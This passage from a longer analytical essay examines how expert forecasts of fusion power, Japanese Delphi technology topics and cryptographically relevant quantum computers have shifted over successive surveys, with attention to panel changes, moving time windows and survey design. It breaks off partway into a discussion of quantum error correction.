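Since 2021 the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, has surveyed private fusion companies every year. It asks them to choose the band of years in which the first fusion plant anywhere will deliver electricity to the grid. The results are shares of companies, not probabilities. If every company thought a plant was only slightly more likely than not to deliver electricity by 2040, the share for 2040 would be 100%.

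The early results come from the Fusion Industry Association's own presentations. *The FIA* (2021) gives 83% for "the 2030s or before", and *Summary of Private Fusion Enterprise*, by the association's chief executive, Holland (2022), gives 93%. The next three rows of the table follow the charts in the association's *The global fusion industry in 2023* (2023), *The global fusion industry in 2024* (2024) and *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025). The last row is from the association's announcement of its 2026 results, in the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). The Fusion Industry Association counts its band for 2036 to 2040 as part of the 2030s.

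| Survey | Companies | Answers on first plant | On the grid by 2035 | On the grid by end of 2030s | Commercially viable by end of 2030s | Money raised to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | – | – | 83% | – | $1.9bn |
| 2022 | 33 | – | – | 93% | 84% | $4.8bn |
| 2023 | 43 | 40 | 63% | 88% | 78% | $6.2bn |
| 2024 | 45 | 37 | 70% | 89% | 77% | $7.1bn |
| 2025 | 53 | 45 | 53% | 84% | 66% | $9.8bn |
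| 2026 | 56 | – | – | 71% | – | $14.2bn |

The share of fusion companies that expected fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s was 71% in 2021, according to The Engineer, and 71% again in 2026. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) nevertheless reports that the companies' confidence has grown, comparing the 2026 figure with "over two-thirds" of 35 companies in 2021. But 35 was the number of companies known then, and 12 of them declined to take part in the survey, according to *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s* (Banks, 2021), also in Physics World.

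Physics World's reading could be partly right, because the wording of the two surveys differed. In 2021, 71% of companies said that a 2030s target was "achievable", whereas in 2026 the same share expected the plant to run by then. A company can think a target achievable without expecting anyone to meet it, so confidence may have grown somewhat even though the share did not. However, the association's own figure for 2021 is 83%, and Power Engineering International's *Nuclear Fusion* (2022) used it as the baseline for a rise to 93% a year later. The 71% and 83% figures for 2021 must come from different questions or different sets of answers, because another 20% of companies chose the 2040s or 2050s, and 83% and 20% add up to more than 100%. The 71% of 2026 is a fall from either 83% in 2021 or 84% in 2025.

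The 2026 announcement says that 71% expect the first plant to deliver "commercial electricity" by the 2030s. This could mean power on the grid or power from a plant cheap and efficient enough to be commercially viable, which the survey asks about separately. On commercial viability, the share in 2025 was 66%, so 71% would be a rise. The direction of the change therefore depends on what "commercial" means here. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) takes the figure to mean power on the grid, which is the more natural reading of "deliver".

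If the share did fall, the companies need not have received bad news. A single forecaster who assumed a constant hazard and gave an 83% chance of fusion by the end of the 2030s in mid-2021 would give 73% in mid-2026 after learning nothing, which is close to the 71% observed. This explains less of the drop between the last two surveys, since the same kind of forecaster would have gone only from 84% in 2025 to 82% in 2026. Changes in the panel could account for much of the rest. Six companies joined between the two surveys and three withdrew. If all three that left had expected fusion by the end of the 2030s, none of the six newcomers did, and every other company repeated its 2025 answer, the share would have dropped to 73%. That is an extreme case, but it is consistent with the published percentages.

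The clearest change between 2024 and 2025 was a shift to later dates within the 2030s. The share of companies expecting the first plant by 2035 fell from 70% to 53%, and the number choosing the late 2030s doubled from seven to 14, as *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey* (Jones, 2025) also reports. Yet the association's 2025 report said confidence was "stronger than ever". A year earlier the association had declared, "We have not seen timelines slip", which was fair for 2023 to 2024. But the Fusion Industry Association (2024) also presented a fall from 93% to 88% in the figure for the end of the 2030s on a slide headed "Growing Confidence". The charts are therefore a better guide than the headings to which way the forecasts moved.

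### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Fusion companies have reasons to name early dates. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) points out that a start-up struggles to raise money without a clear route to revenue. The association publishes what companies report about themselves. It admits as members only companies with private investment and a plan for commercial fusion, and the non-members it surveys are in the same business. For comparison, TechSpot cites Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, who is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, with a commercial reactor around mid-century.

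In the 2025 survey, 31 companies expected to deliver power to the grid themselves by 2035, but only 24 expected any plant in the world to do so by then. If a company's own plant is running in 2035, the first plant must be running too, so at least seven companies either skipped the general question or contradicted themselves. The association attributes differences between its charts to different companies answering each question. That is barely possible here, because eight companies did not answer the general question. It seems at least as likely that some companies gave a target when asked about themselves and a forecast when asked about the industry. From 2023 to 2025, the share of companies expecting to reach the grid themselves by 2035 rose from 63% to 76%, while the share expecting any plant to do so fell from 63% to 53%. The question about the first plant anywhere is probably the better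 one to follow, because a company can answer it cautiously without casting doubt on its own plans.

Comparing one survey with the next would mostly cancel a constant bias, but the panel of companies keeps changing. At least 33 of the 56 companies in the 2026 survey were not in the 2021 survey. The 2023 survey added 13 companies and lost three. People who don't expect fusion until 2070 rarely start fusion companies, and companies that run out of money or give up stop answering. Their missed dates then drop out of the survey, while new companies join with new plans. The panel could therefore keep forecasting the 2030s for some time even if most companies were falling behind schedule.

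The companies' dates also depend on money, as the American planners' did in 1976. In 2025 the companies together wanted $77 billion more to bring their first plants into operation, about eight times what the industry had raised, though the association doesn't expect all of them to succeed. In its 2024 report the association warned that companies would miss their targets if private funding grew by only $1 billion a year. Funding grew by $2.6 billion in the next year and $4.5 billion in the year after. On the likelier reading, the share of companies expecting fusion by the end of the 2030s still fell from 89% to 71%, when it should have risen if lack of money had been the main thing holding the dates back.

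### Changes and events

Takeda and colleagues link the turn in expectations for commercial plants to successful experiments in the late 1990s at JET in England and JT-60 in Japan. Both were tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold extremely hot gas in place with magnetic fields. The fitted curve does peak soon afterwards, in 2001, but the individual figures were 81 years in 2004 and 70 in one article from 2005, and a lasting fall began only around 2014. If the experiments made people more hopeful, the change took more than a decade to appear in the published figures.

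To explain the turn in forecasts for demonstration plants, Takeda and colleagues point to the arrival of private companies and to milestones around 2010 in two public projects, ITER (an international tokamak under construction in France) and the National Ignition Facility (NIF, a laser laboratory in California). But the fitted curve peaks in 2006, before most of this, and a parabola's peak depends on all the points, so it can't date a turn to within a few years. Private funding was still close to zero in 2015, according to Paz-Soldan's chart, and fits much better with the cluster of shorter waits from 2020 to 2022, when eight of 11 figures were between 17 and 20 years. Takeda and colleagues credit the companies with much of that change, though they concede that the turn began before the companies arrived. But three of those eight figures repeat official American or British targets for pilot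 plants around 2040, so they reflect government plans as much as anyone's assessment of the evidence.

The best-known result in the field had no visible effect on the companies' forecast dates. In December 2022 NIF achieved ignition when its lasers put about 2 megajoules into a fuel target that released just over 3. In the next survey, the share of companies expecting grid power by the end of the 2030s fell from 93% to 88%. The number expecting it by 2035 rose from 18 to 25, but the association attributed this partly to a higher response rate. A small reaction would have been reasonable, because the lasers had drawn about 422 megajoules of electricity and only nine of the 43 companies surveyed in 2023 used NIF's general approach, while 21 relied on magnetic fields. If ignition affected forecasts, the nine should have changed theirs more than the 21, but the association's charts combine the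 two groups.

ITER's delays fit the change in forecasts better, at least in timing. In 2018 its managers planned to switch it on in 2025, and by 2021 the start had moved to the late 2020s. In July 2024 they put off the start of research to 2034. In the next company survey, the share expecting grid power by 2035 fell from 70% to 53%. But most of these companies present themselves as a faster alternative to ITER, and none of them named it as a reason in the published answers. Eight new companies also joined the survey that year.

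Forecasts from individual companies give a cleaner comparison than the surveys, because the respondent stays the same. In 2023 Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded fusion company, expected its demonstration machine, SPARC, to run in 2025 and its first power plant to be finished in the early 2030s. SPARC was still under construction at the end of 2025. In September 2026 the company's head told G20 representatives that fusion could supply the American grid in the early 2030s, according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). The plant's expected date had not changed even though SPARC, which is supposed to prove the design, was late, so there is now less time between the two. Helion Energy agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and in September 2026 it still gave 2028 as the start date.

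## Japan's national technology surveys since 1971

The fusion forecasts came from different people, many of whom gave dates without being asked. The Japanese government, by contrast, has surveyed specialists about every five years since 1971. Each survey lists several hundred *topics*, each a sentence describing a future technology or service, and the government publishes an expected year for almost all of them. Some topics reappear in survey after survey, so one can follow their expected dates over decades, and many of those dates have now passed.

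### A questionnaire answered twice

The surveys use the Delphi method. According to *Foresight and Roadmapping Methodology*, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s for military purposes. In 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used it for a broad RAND study of the long-term future. Respondents answer separately and see the group's answers between rounds, so anyone whose forecast date is far from the middle can reconsider it or keep it. In *Shaping the Future*, Cuhls (2016) sees this as an advantage for Japan because experts can reach a consensus without confronting each other. Cuhls adds that Japan was the first country to hold such surveys regularly.

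The 1971 survey had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents. The 2019 survey had 702 topics, and 5,352 people answered its second round, according to the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which has run the series since 1992. Most people answer only a small part of the list, so each topic gets far fewer answers than these totals.

Each respondent picks a year or a range of years, and the organisers publish the middle answer. This isn't quite a median date in the sense used so far, because respondents don't give probabilities. In the tenth survey, respondents named a year only if they had first said that the topic would be realized (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016, *Analysis of "Future Perspectives by Field"*). Those who chose "will not be realized" or "don't know" had no effect on the published year. If half a panel switched to one of these answers and the other half kept theirs,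 the year could stay the same.

The dates are also conditional. According to NISTEP's full Japanese report on the ninth survey, *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), respondents had to assume that the next 30 years would bring no world war and no natural disaster big enough to overturn the economy. Respondents chose among periods of five or ten years in the ninth survey, could name any year up to 2050 in the tenth, and chose among five-year periods in the eleventh. Small changes in a topic's date across these editions may therefore come from the answer format.

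### Dates that stayed the same distance away

In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) followed several topics through the first five surveys. The table gives the expected year in each survey. "Same" means the wording had not changed since the previous survey.

| Topic | 1971 | 1977 | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency medical network | 1986 | 1990 (same) | 1997 | – | 2003 |
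| Traffic control system for cities | 1983 | 1996 (same) | 1997 | 1998 | 2003 (same) |
| Measures against cancer metastasis | – | 1993 | 1999 and 2003 | 2002 and 2005 (same) | 2007 and 2011 |
| Large amorphous solar cells, over 20% efficient | – | – | – | 1998 | 2004 (same) |

Experts always expected the prevention of metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, to be at least 15 years away, and each survey that included it gave a later date than the one before. In 2010 they expected a drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. The 2032 date was 21 to 25 years later than the dates for practical use that experts had given in 1992.

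Changes in wording make some of these revisions hard to interpret. The metastasis topic was about developing effective measures in 1987 and about putting them to practical use in 1992, so part of the postponement reflects a more demanding goal. The emergency network topic was about getting patients quickly to the right hospital in 1971, but by 1992 it was about ambulances and hospitals exchanging images and data.

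The cleanest comparisons are between questions whose wording did not change. There are six, counting the two metastasis dates separately. The forecast dates slipped by a total of 33 years over a total of 32 years between surveys, and constant-hazard drift alone would have moved them by 32 years. On average, then, these revisions give no sign that the experts had become more or less hopeful. The individual slips range from two years in five for one of the metastasis dates to 13 years in six for traffic control. The latter is more than twice the constant-hazard drift, so either the experts had become much more pessimistic about traffic control or different experts had answered. The number of respondents to the whole survey had fallen from 2,482 to 1,316.

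The four topics are a small and unrepresentative sample. Yokoo chose three of them to illustrate failure, and there is no reason to repeat a topic in its old form if it comes true early. The survey design may also keep expected dates at a constant distance from the survey. Each of the first five surveys looked about 30 years ahead, and the last year covered moved from 2000 to 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. Yokoo notes that expected dates are normally 15 to 20 years after the survey. Experts with no firm view on metastasis could have produced much the same series by dating it 15 to 20 years ahead, like most other topics.

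The two dates for metastasis also show how much a forecast date depends on who answers. The organisers placed the topic in both medicine and life science, so two groups of experts dated the same milestone in each survey. Their answers differed by four years in 1982, three in 1987 and four in 1992. A revision of three or four years between surveys could therefore come entirely from a change in the mix of specialists.

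A shrinking wait did not reliably show which topics were getting closer. The wait for the emergency network fell from 15 years in 1971 to 11 in 1992, and Yokoo judges that most of what the early surveys described has been achieved. But the wait for traffic control also fell, from 19 years in 1977 to 11 in 1987, and stayed there. Yokoo lists that topic as unrealized, except for the 1982 version, which was partly realized.

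### Computers, networks and the topics that disappeared

The experts did better on computer networks. In 1971 they expected a worldwide reservation system for transport and large hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1982 they expected a data network linking Japan to almost every country by 1994, and in 1992 an electronic library of books, pictures and films, in widespread use by 2005. These topics differ too much for their dates to be treated as revisions of one forecast. The internet now provides these services, although none of the topics named it. The forecasts succeeded partly because they specified services and left the technology open. In 1992 the experts also expected an international network using ISDN, a standard for sending data over telephone lines, by 2004. Yokoo counts this forecast as a failure because another technology arrived first.

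Another problem with following forecast dates over time is that the number of topics on a subject can change between surveys, as it did for artificial intelligence. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Changes in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched the roughly 10,000 topics in all twelve surveys for the terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence". They found 13 topics in 1987, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, five in 2001, one in 2005 and none in 2010. The number then rose to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the latest survey, published in 2025. They link the two peaks to the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010.

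When interest in AI fell, the committees that choose topics mostly stopped asking about it, so the loss of confidence could not show up as later forecast dates. A chip able to understand emotions was a topic in 1997, 2001 and 2005, and its importance score fell from 64 to 59 to 49 before the committees dropped it. The keyword search somewhat exaggerates the gap because it misses topics such as the 2010 survey's group on "intelligence support", none of which contained either search term. Even so, there are few AI dates to compare from the years when opinion was at its lowest.

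### Breakthroughs that came early

In the 1997 survey, experts expected scientists to be able to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when researchers in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, this way, 18 years earlier than forecast.

Experts in 1971 had come closer. They expected a technique for producing genetically identical laboratory animals from cultured body cells by 2000, three years after Dolly. Dolly was a sheep, not a laboratory mouse, but both goals depended on growing an animal from a body cell. Experts in 1997 had 26 more years of evidence, yet they expected the technique in 2015, which was 15 years later and further from the true date. The expected wait still shrank, from 29 years to 18. In the 1992 survey, the expected date for a related topic, growing an animal from an embryonic stem cell, was 2011.

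Yokoo blames the use of the median, which hides the opinion of a far-sighted minority. In another example, from Yokoo and Koshiba, some respondents to the fourth survey wrote comments suggesting that high-temperature superconductors might come soon, a few months before physicists discovered them in 1986. The published result did not reflect these comments. Reducing many answers to one date does lose minority opinions like these, but that doesn't mean organisers should trust the minority, because on most topics some people name very early dates and nobody can tell beforehand which of them are right.

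Many life science topics besides cloning were also realized earlier than experts expected. In the 1992 survey, 46 life science topics had expected dates after 2010, and assessors judged 29 of them, or 63%, to be at least partly realized by the end of 2009. If each topic had really had a 50% chance of being realized by its expected date, fewer than half should have been realized by then. In energy and space, where many expected dates were also distant, only one or two topics were realized early. Yokoo suspects that experts in life science and medicine assume their goals will take a long time, and so miss discoveries that change the pace.

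### What the 70% success rate measures

Since 1992 the organisers have asked experts to judge which of the older topics have come true. Cuhls reports that 69%, 68%, 73% and 66% of the topics in the first four surveys were fully or partly realized, and Yokoo reports about 70% for the first five combined. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2023) later found a share of about 70% again, for 1,596 topics from the sixth and seventh surveys and those from the fifth that earlier assessors had judged unrealized.

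The realization rate varies by field. It was high in health, medicine, life science, safety and the environment, and low in transport and energy. Information technology had a particularly high share of fully realized topics. The 2010 survey had a separate group of topics for fusion, which is part of energy, but Yokoo does not follow the forecast dates for those topics from survey to survey.

These percentages show how often the experts picked achievable goals, but give little information about the accuracy of their timing. Yokoo states that the assessors did not compare expected with actual years, because it is often hard to tell exactly when a topic was realized. The Institute for Future Engineering's assessors also sorted topics by whether and why they had come true, not by when. A topic expected in 1985 that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success. The success rate can also rise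 simply because the assessors wait longer. Yokoo reports that the share of fully realized topics increases with time, while about 30% stay unrealized.

"Partly realized" is a generous category. In the later assessment it could include unclearly defined topics that had come true to some degree. In 2009 assessors applied it to AI that imitates the brain's thought processes, expected in 1992 to arrive by 2017, and to space tourism around the Earth. They also applied it to a topic in which cleaner energy and less waste heat would help balance the Earth's heat budget. This generosity weakens the evidence that life science moved faster than expected, because every example Yokoo lists of a topic realized more than five years early was only partly realized.

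The assessments allow a rough test of the dates. About 20 years after each survey, assessors judged that 20% to 30% of the topics with later expected dates had already been realized, a much lower rate than for all topics. Yokoo also found that topics with early dates came true more often. So the experts could tell nearer goals from more distant ones. This supports comparing the dates of different topics within one survey, but it is not evidence that a topic's new date is better than its old one. Testing that would require matching repeated topics with the years they came true, which neither assessment did.

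### How far dates move in a month

Comparing the two rounds of a Delphi survey shows roughly how much forecast dates change without news about the technology. The rounds of the tenth survey took place in September and October 2014. Between rounds, respondents saw the others' answers and had time to reconsider, but they probably learned little about most of the 932 topics.

Yokoo and Koshiba counted a date as changed if it moved by more than a year. For the year a technology would first work somewhere in the world, 22% of the dates moved later and 6% earlier. For the year it would be in use in Japan, the figures were 25% and 6%. Dates that moved later typically moved by two or three years. Averaged over all topics, including the many that did not move, the date a technology would first work slipped by about half a year. By comparison, under a constant hazard, a forecast date would slip by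 one twelfth of a year each month.

Respondents kept 85% of their dates for when a technology would first work. They moved 11% of the dates towards the most common answer and about 5% away from it. People who had named early years tended to choose later ones, and people who had named years after 2030 tended to choose earlier ones. The method aims for this convergence, but as in the Zurich experiment with students' estimates, agreement after seeing other people's answers does not prove accuracy.

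Only 45% of the first-round respondents answered again, so differences between the two rounds reflect both the influence of seeing the group's opinion and the change in who answered. Yokoo and Koshiba therefore also compared the rounds using only people who answered both, and found that 20% to 30% of the dates still moved. They then compared the first-round answers of people who stayed with those of people who dropped out. The two groups were similar in age, employer and type of work, but their answers differed more than those from the two rounds did. Losing half the panel could thus change the results more than showing people the group's opinion.

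Small panels add to the uncertainty, with an average of 29 people answering each topic in the second round. If answers are independent and normally distributed, and the middle half spans eight years, sampling error alone would typically change the forecast date by about two years from one survey to the next, which is about as large as the shifts between rounds. A revision of two or three years on a single topic is therefore weak evidence.

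The tenth survey's results are also not directly comparable with earlier ones. NISTEP based its main results on the second round in the ninth survey but on the first round in the tenth, to preserve a wider range of opinion. Forecast dates tend to move later in the second round, so experts whose views had not changed would have looked slightly more optimistic in the tenth survey than in the ninth.

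### Forecasts meant to change the outcome

Cuhls, who worked on the German side of a partnership with the Japanese organisers, calls it "nonsense" to treat the survey results as predictions and check them, because she thinks the surveys are meant to help people discuss possible futures and choose among them. If a survey leads a government to abandon a technology it no longer wants, assessors will record a failed forecast even though the survey served its purpose. Forecasts can also bring about the outcomes they predict. Cuhls reports that in 1972 Japanese ministries used the Delphi results to encourage companies to bet on the fax machine.

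The reasons assessors gave for failure allow a partial check of Cuhls's objection. If changed priorities explained most of the unrealized topics, assessors should mainly have cited low demand or social obstacles. These reasons were fairly common in the first two surveys, which had many topics about society. But technical problems were the most frequent reason overall, and their share grew from survey to survey. In medicine and health, they accounted for more than 75% of the failures. Assessors attributed about 30% of the unrealized topics in the fourth and fifth surveys to a competing technology, which is also a forecasting error rather than a decision to stop. Changed priorities therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

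It is harder to judge whether a survey has the opposite effect and helps its forecasts come true. Topics that respondents considered less important were realized less often, as one would expect if the surveys directed money towards the important ones. But experts may also call a technology important because many people are already working on it. And a topic on metastasis was not realized, even though it was among the 100 most important topics that experts in 1992 expected to be realized by 2009.

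The surveys may no longer have much influence. Cuhls reports that an evaluation of the programme, submitted to the government's science council, included the criticism that policymakers did not know about it at all. NISTEP's *Outline of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (2024) nevertheless gives the survey's purpose as providing evidence for the government's science and technology plans. An official who uses an expected date to decide what to fund needs to know how reliable such dates have been, even if the survey also serves other purposes.

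The objection also applies less to revisions than to single forecasts. Suppose experts forecast a new battery for 2040, a ministry responds by doubling the research budget, and the next panel forecasts 2034. The first forecast may turn out wrong because people acted on it, but the revision would still carry information about progress, since the extra research had made an earlier date more likely.

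## Quantum computers that break encryption: annual surveys since 2019

Annual surveys ask quantum computing researchers how likely it is that someone will build a machine able to break today's encryption within 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 years. Japan's surveys, held roughly twice a decade, ask when a technology will arrive, and the published date can obscure how many respondents doubted that it would arrive at all. Probabilities reflect that doubt as well as expected timing, and yearly surveys make it easier to match a revision to the experiments that came before it.

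The question concerns RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a number 2,048 binary digits long. No known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a useful time, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer do it. Specialists call a machine that could break widely used encryption a *cryptographically relevant quantum computer* (CRQC). Attackers can already copy encrypted messages and keep them until a CRQC exists. An organisation that must keep data secret for ten years and needs seven years to replace its encryption is therefore at risk if a CRQC arrives within 17 years.

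The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial industry, has published the survey since 2019. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani run it at evolutionQ, a company Mosca co-founded. The company sells products and services that protect against quantum attacks, as Mosca and Piani (2024) disclose in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, and forecasts that such attacks will come soon help to sell them. But the experts supply the probabilities, and the company's interest has been much the same in every edition, so any bias from it should mostly cancel when one edition's forecasts are compared with the next. The respondents' interests have changed more. By 2024 Mosca and Piani had noticed an increase in academics who also had company roles, including some who had founded companies.

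### Seven ranges and two averages

Since 2019, the main question has been how likely it is that a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours will exist within each period. Respondents choose one of seven probability ranges. Mosca and Piani average the answers twice, first using the lowest value in each chosen range and then the highest.

| Answer | "Pessimistic" value | "Optimistic" value |
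|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (under 1%) | 0% | 1% |
| Very unlikely (under 5%) | 1% | 5% |
| Unlikely (under 30%) | 5% | 30% |
| About 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Likely (over 70%) | 70% | 95% |
| Very likely (over 95%) | 95% | 99% |
| Extremely likely (over 99%) | 99% | 100% |

"Optimistic" here means that the machine comes sooner, which is bad news for anyone relying on RSA. The true average lies between the two results. The gap between them reflects only the width of the ranges, not how much the experts disagree. They do disagree a great deal. In 2024, four of the 32 thought a CRQC within ten years was extremely unlikely, and two thought it was very likely.

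The next table gives the two averages from four editions, including the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022) and the latest, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Where a report's text gives no average, the figure is calculated from the published counts using the values above.

| Survey | Experts | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
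|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 1–6% | 10–27% | 31% or more |
| 2023 | 37 | 4–11% | 17–31% | 33–54% |
| 2024 | 32 | 5–14% | 19–34% | 39–62% |
| 2025 | 26 | – | 28–49% | 51–70% |

### A ten-year window that moves every year

Every column rises, and in 2024 Mosca and Piani pointed out that the optimistic averages for five and ten years were the highest so far. But these are fixed-horizon probabilities, which can rise without the experts becoming more hopeful, because the deadline moves with each survey. "Within ten years" meant by 2032 in the first row and by 2035 in the last. The invented engineer Carla's ten-year figure rose from 10% to 22% in this way, although she had learned nothing.

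The experts' 2024 answers show how large the effect could be. They gave a CRQC a 5–14% chance by 2029, a 19–34% chance by 2034 and a 39–62% chance by 2039. If nobody has built one by 2029 and nobody has learned anything else, their ten-year forecast will then run to 2039. Once they rule out the five years that have passed, that forecast will be about 35–56% or slightly more, some 20 points higher than in 2024 without any other news.

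Comparing the surveys' averages for the same calendar year removes this effect, assuming that the averages rise in a straight line between the periods each survey asks about. For example, the 2024 survey's estimate for 2035 is one fifth of the way from its ten-year average (2034) to its 15-year average (2039).

| Survey | Chance of a CRQC by 2035 | Chance of a CRQC by 2040 | Median date of the aggregate forecast |
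|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 23% or more | 48% or more | 2040 or earlier |
| 2023 | 23–40% | 42–64% | 2037–2042 |
| 2024 | 23–40% | 43–66% | 2037–2042 |
| 2025 | 28–49% | 51–70% | 2035–2040 |

The estimates no longer rise steadily. Between 2023 and 2024, the optimistic average for a CRQC within ten years rose from 31% to 34%, but the chance of one by 2035 did not change. In 2025, that chance rose by five percentage points on the pessimistic average and nine on the optimistic one, and the median date moved about two years earlier.

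The ten-year figure rose 15 points, from 34% to 49%, but the moving window accounts for six of them, leaving nine. A forecaster who learned nothing between the two surveys would have lowered their estimate for 2035 by a point or two, because a year had passed without a CRQC, so the revision to explain is slightly larger than nine points. If the experts answered the 2025 survey more than 12 months after the previous one, every extra three months would take about 1.4 points off the optimistic rise.

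The 15-year forecasts from 2020 and the ten-year forecasts from 2025 both estimate the chance of a CRQC by 2035. In a commentary on the 2025 report, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), the security consultant Marin Ivezic writes that Mosca and Piani acknowledge that the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s. Experts had thus once thought a CRQC by about 2035 more likely, even though the 2025 survey produced the highest ten-year figure in the series.

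Mosca and Piani warn against reading this decline as a sign of a slowdown. Some decline should be expected as time passes, but it should be small if the experts of 2020 saw little chance of a CRQC by 2025. A much larger decline would mean that the field had made less progress than those experts expected, or that different experts were answering.

### The dip of 2022 and 2023

According to Ivezic, Mosca and Piani's 2025 report describes the lower estimates of 2022 and 2023 as a temporary dip. They attribute the dip to more sober expectations after the pandemic, when venture capital became scarcer and some research programmes paused. On this view, the 2025 answers return to the earlier trend and exceed it.

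They gave a different explanation in the 2022 report, suggesting that the previous year's answers might have been "extra optimistic", which would make 2021 the unusual year rather than 2022. The averages don't show which year was unusual, because high optimism in 2021 and low optimism in 2022 would both appear as a drop between the two years.

Respondents' comments only partly support the funding explanation. Some experts worried about funding, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. But two experts in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* had lowered their forecasts because of technical problems they saw in the laboratory. One, a regular respondent, expected the leading type of superconducting qubit to hit a limit on scaling "very soon". The other, Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, a physicist at Saarland University, thought the field was "slightly behind schedule" because error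 correction had not yet reached the point where it did more good than harm.

The 2023 results also show how easily a reader can mistake the direction of a change. Mosca and Piani (2024), summarizing that year's survey in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, reported that the ten-year chance was "up from 27%" to 31%. But in the full report they concluded that the experts had, if anything, pushed a CRQC slightly further into the future. The second reading is better, because the pessimistic average for 2035 was the same as the year before and the one for 2040 had fallen from 48% to 42%.

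They suspected that some of this fall came from changes in who answered, because the delay was smaller among the 18 people who had answered every survey. By 2024, only 14 people had taken part every year since 2019. When Mosca and Piani lined up the six surveys by calendar year, the estimates agreed fairly well, and those of the 14 agreed even better. They take this to mean that the experts see continuous progress.

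That is reasonable as long as "continuous" means "about as fast as expected". If someone in both 2019 and 2024 gives the same chance of a CRQC by 2029, progress over those five years was roughly what that person expected. The 14 respondents' answers are therefore good evidence against a slowdown up to 2024, and equally good evidence against a speed-up. However, people who keep answering the same questionnaire for six years may be unusually attached to their earlier views.

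At least one regular respondent chose not to revise, writing in 2023, "I have given the same approximate probability estimates since 2019," and adding that the resulting delay in the predicted date was intentional. Repeating the same fixed-horizon probabilities moves the median date one year later each year, as a constant hazard does. Another expert wrote in 2022 that within 20 years researchers would either have reached the goal or understood what prevented it. In 2024, apparently the same person made a nearly identical comment, with a deadline of 20 to 25 years.

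### Could three people have produced the 2025 jump?

Ivezic doubts that the 15-point jump in 2025 means much. With only 26 respondents and such wide ranges, he argues, two or three people changing their answer could produce a headline-grabbing change in the average. (He also overstates part of the jump, giving the previous year's pessimistic ten-year average as 14%. It was 19%, and 14% was the optimistic average for five years.)

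His claim doesn't fit the arithmetic if the same 26 people answered both times. The largest single step, from "unlikely" to "about 50%", raises an expert's optimistic value from 30% to 70%. One such move adds 1.5 points to the average, so three add 4.6 points, and it takes about ten to add 15. Even if three people went from the lowest range to the highest, the average would rise by only 11.4 points.

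But not all of the same people answered each survey. The survey had nearly fifty respondents in 2021, according to the Global Risk Institute's *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report*, and the number has fallen every year since. The counts for the ten-year question suggest how much this could matter. The 2025 counts are calculated from the numbers Ivezic quotes.

| Chance of a CRQC within ten years | Experts in 2024 | Experts in 2025 |
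|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 15 | 7 |
| 5–30% | 7 | 6 |
| About 50% | 5 | 7 |
| Over 70% | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 32 | 26 |

The number of experts who thought a CRQC at least about 50% likely rose only from ten to 13, while the number of sceptics fell by more than half. The missing sceptics either changed their minds or stopped answering, and the total number of respondents fell by six.

Suppose that the six most pessimistic experts of 2024 dropped out and everyone else repeated their answers. The optimistic average would have risen from 34% to 42%. If three of the remaining 26 then moved up by two ranges each, two of them from "very unlikely" to "about 50%" and one from "unlikely" to "likely", it would have reached 49%. So, with those six gone, only three people would have had to change their answers to produce the published result. This is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that sceptics were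 the ones who left, but we can't rule it out from the published totals. The pool did change in other ways. For example, it included researchers working in China in 2024 but none in 2025.

Chance could also explain much of the rise. If each survey had drawn a new random sample from a large population of experts whose views never changed, the optimistic averages from two surveys would typically differ by nine or ten points. The 15-point jump is not much larger than that, and the nine points left after allowing for the moving window are about what chance would produce. The real error is smaller because many people answer year after year, but we can't tell by how much from the totals.

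The ranges also add some noise. Mosca and Piani note that someone whose estimate is around 25–35% could reasonably choose either "unlikely" or "about 50%". A change from 29% to 31% would raise the figure used for that person in the optimistic average by 40 points. In 2024 they therefore invited respondents to add an exact figure, and 12 did so.

So Ivezic is wrong about the mechanism but has a good case for caution. Comparing the answers of people who responded in both 2024 and 2025 would do most to settle the question, because it would show whether the missing sceptics had changed their minds.

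### What the experts had seen

Some of the evidence behind the revision concerns error correction. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which lose it easily. Engineers therefore spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many unreliable physical ones, so that the machine can detect and correct errors. This works only if the physical qubits are reliable enough, because otherwise adding more of them introduces more errors than it removes.

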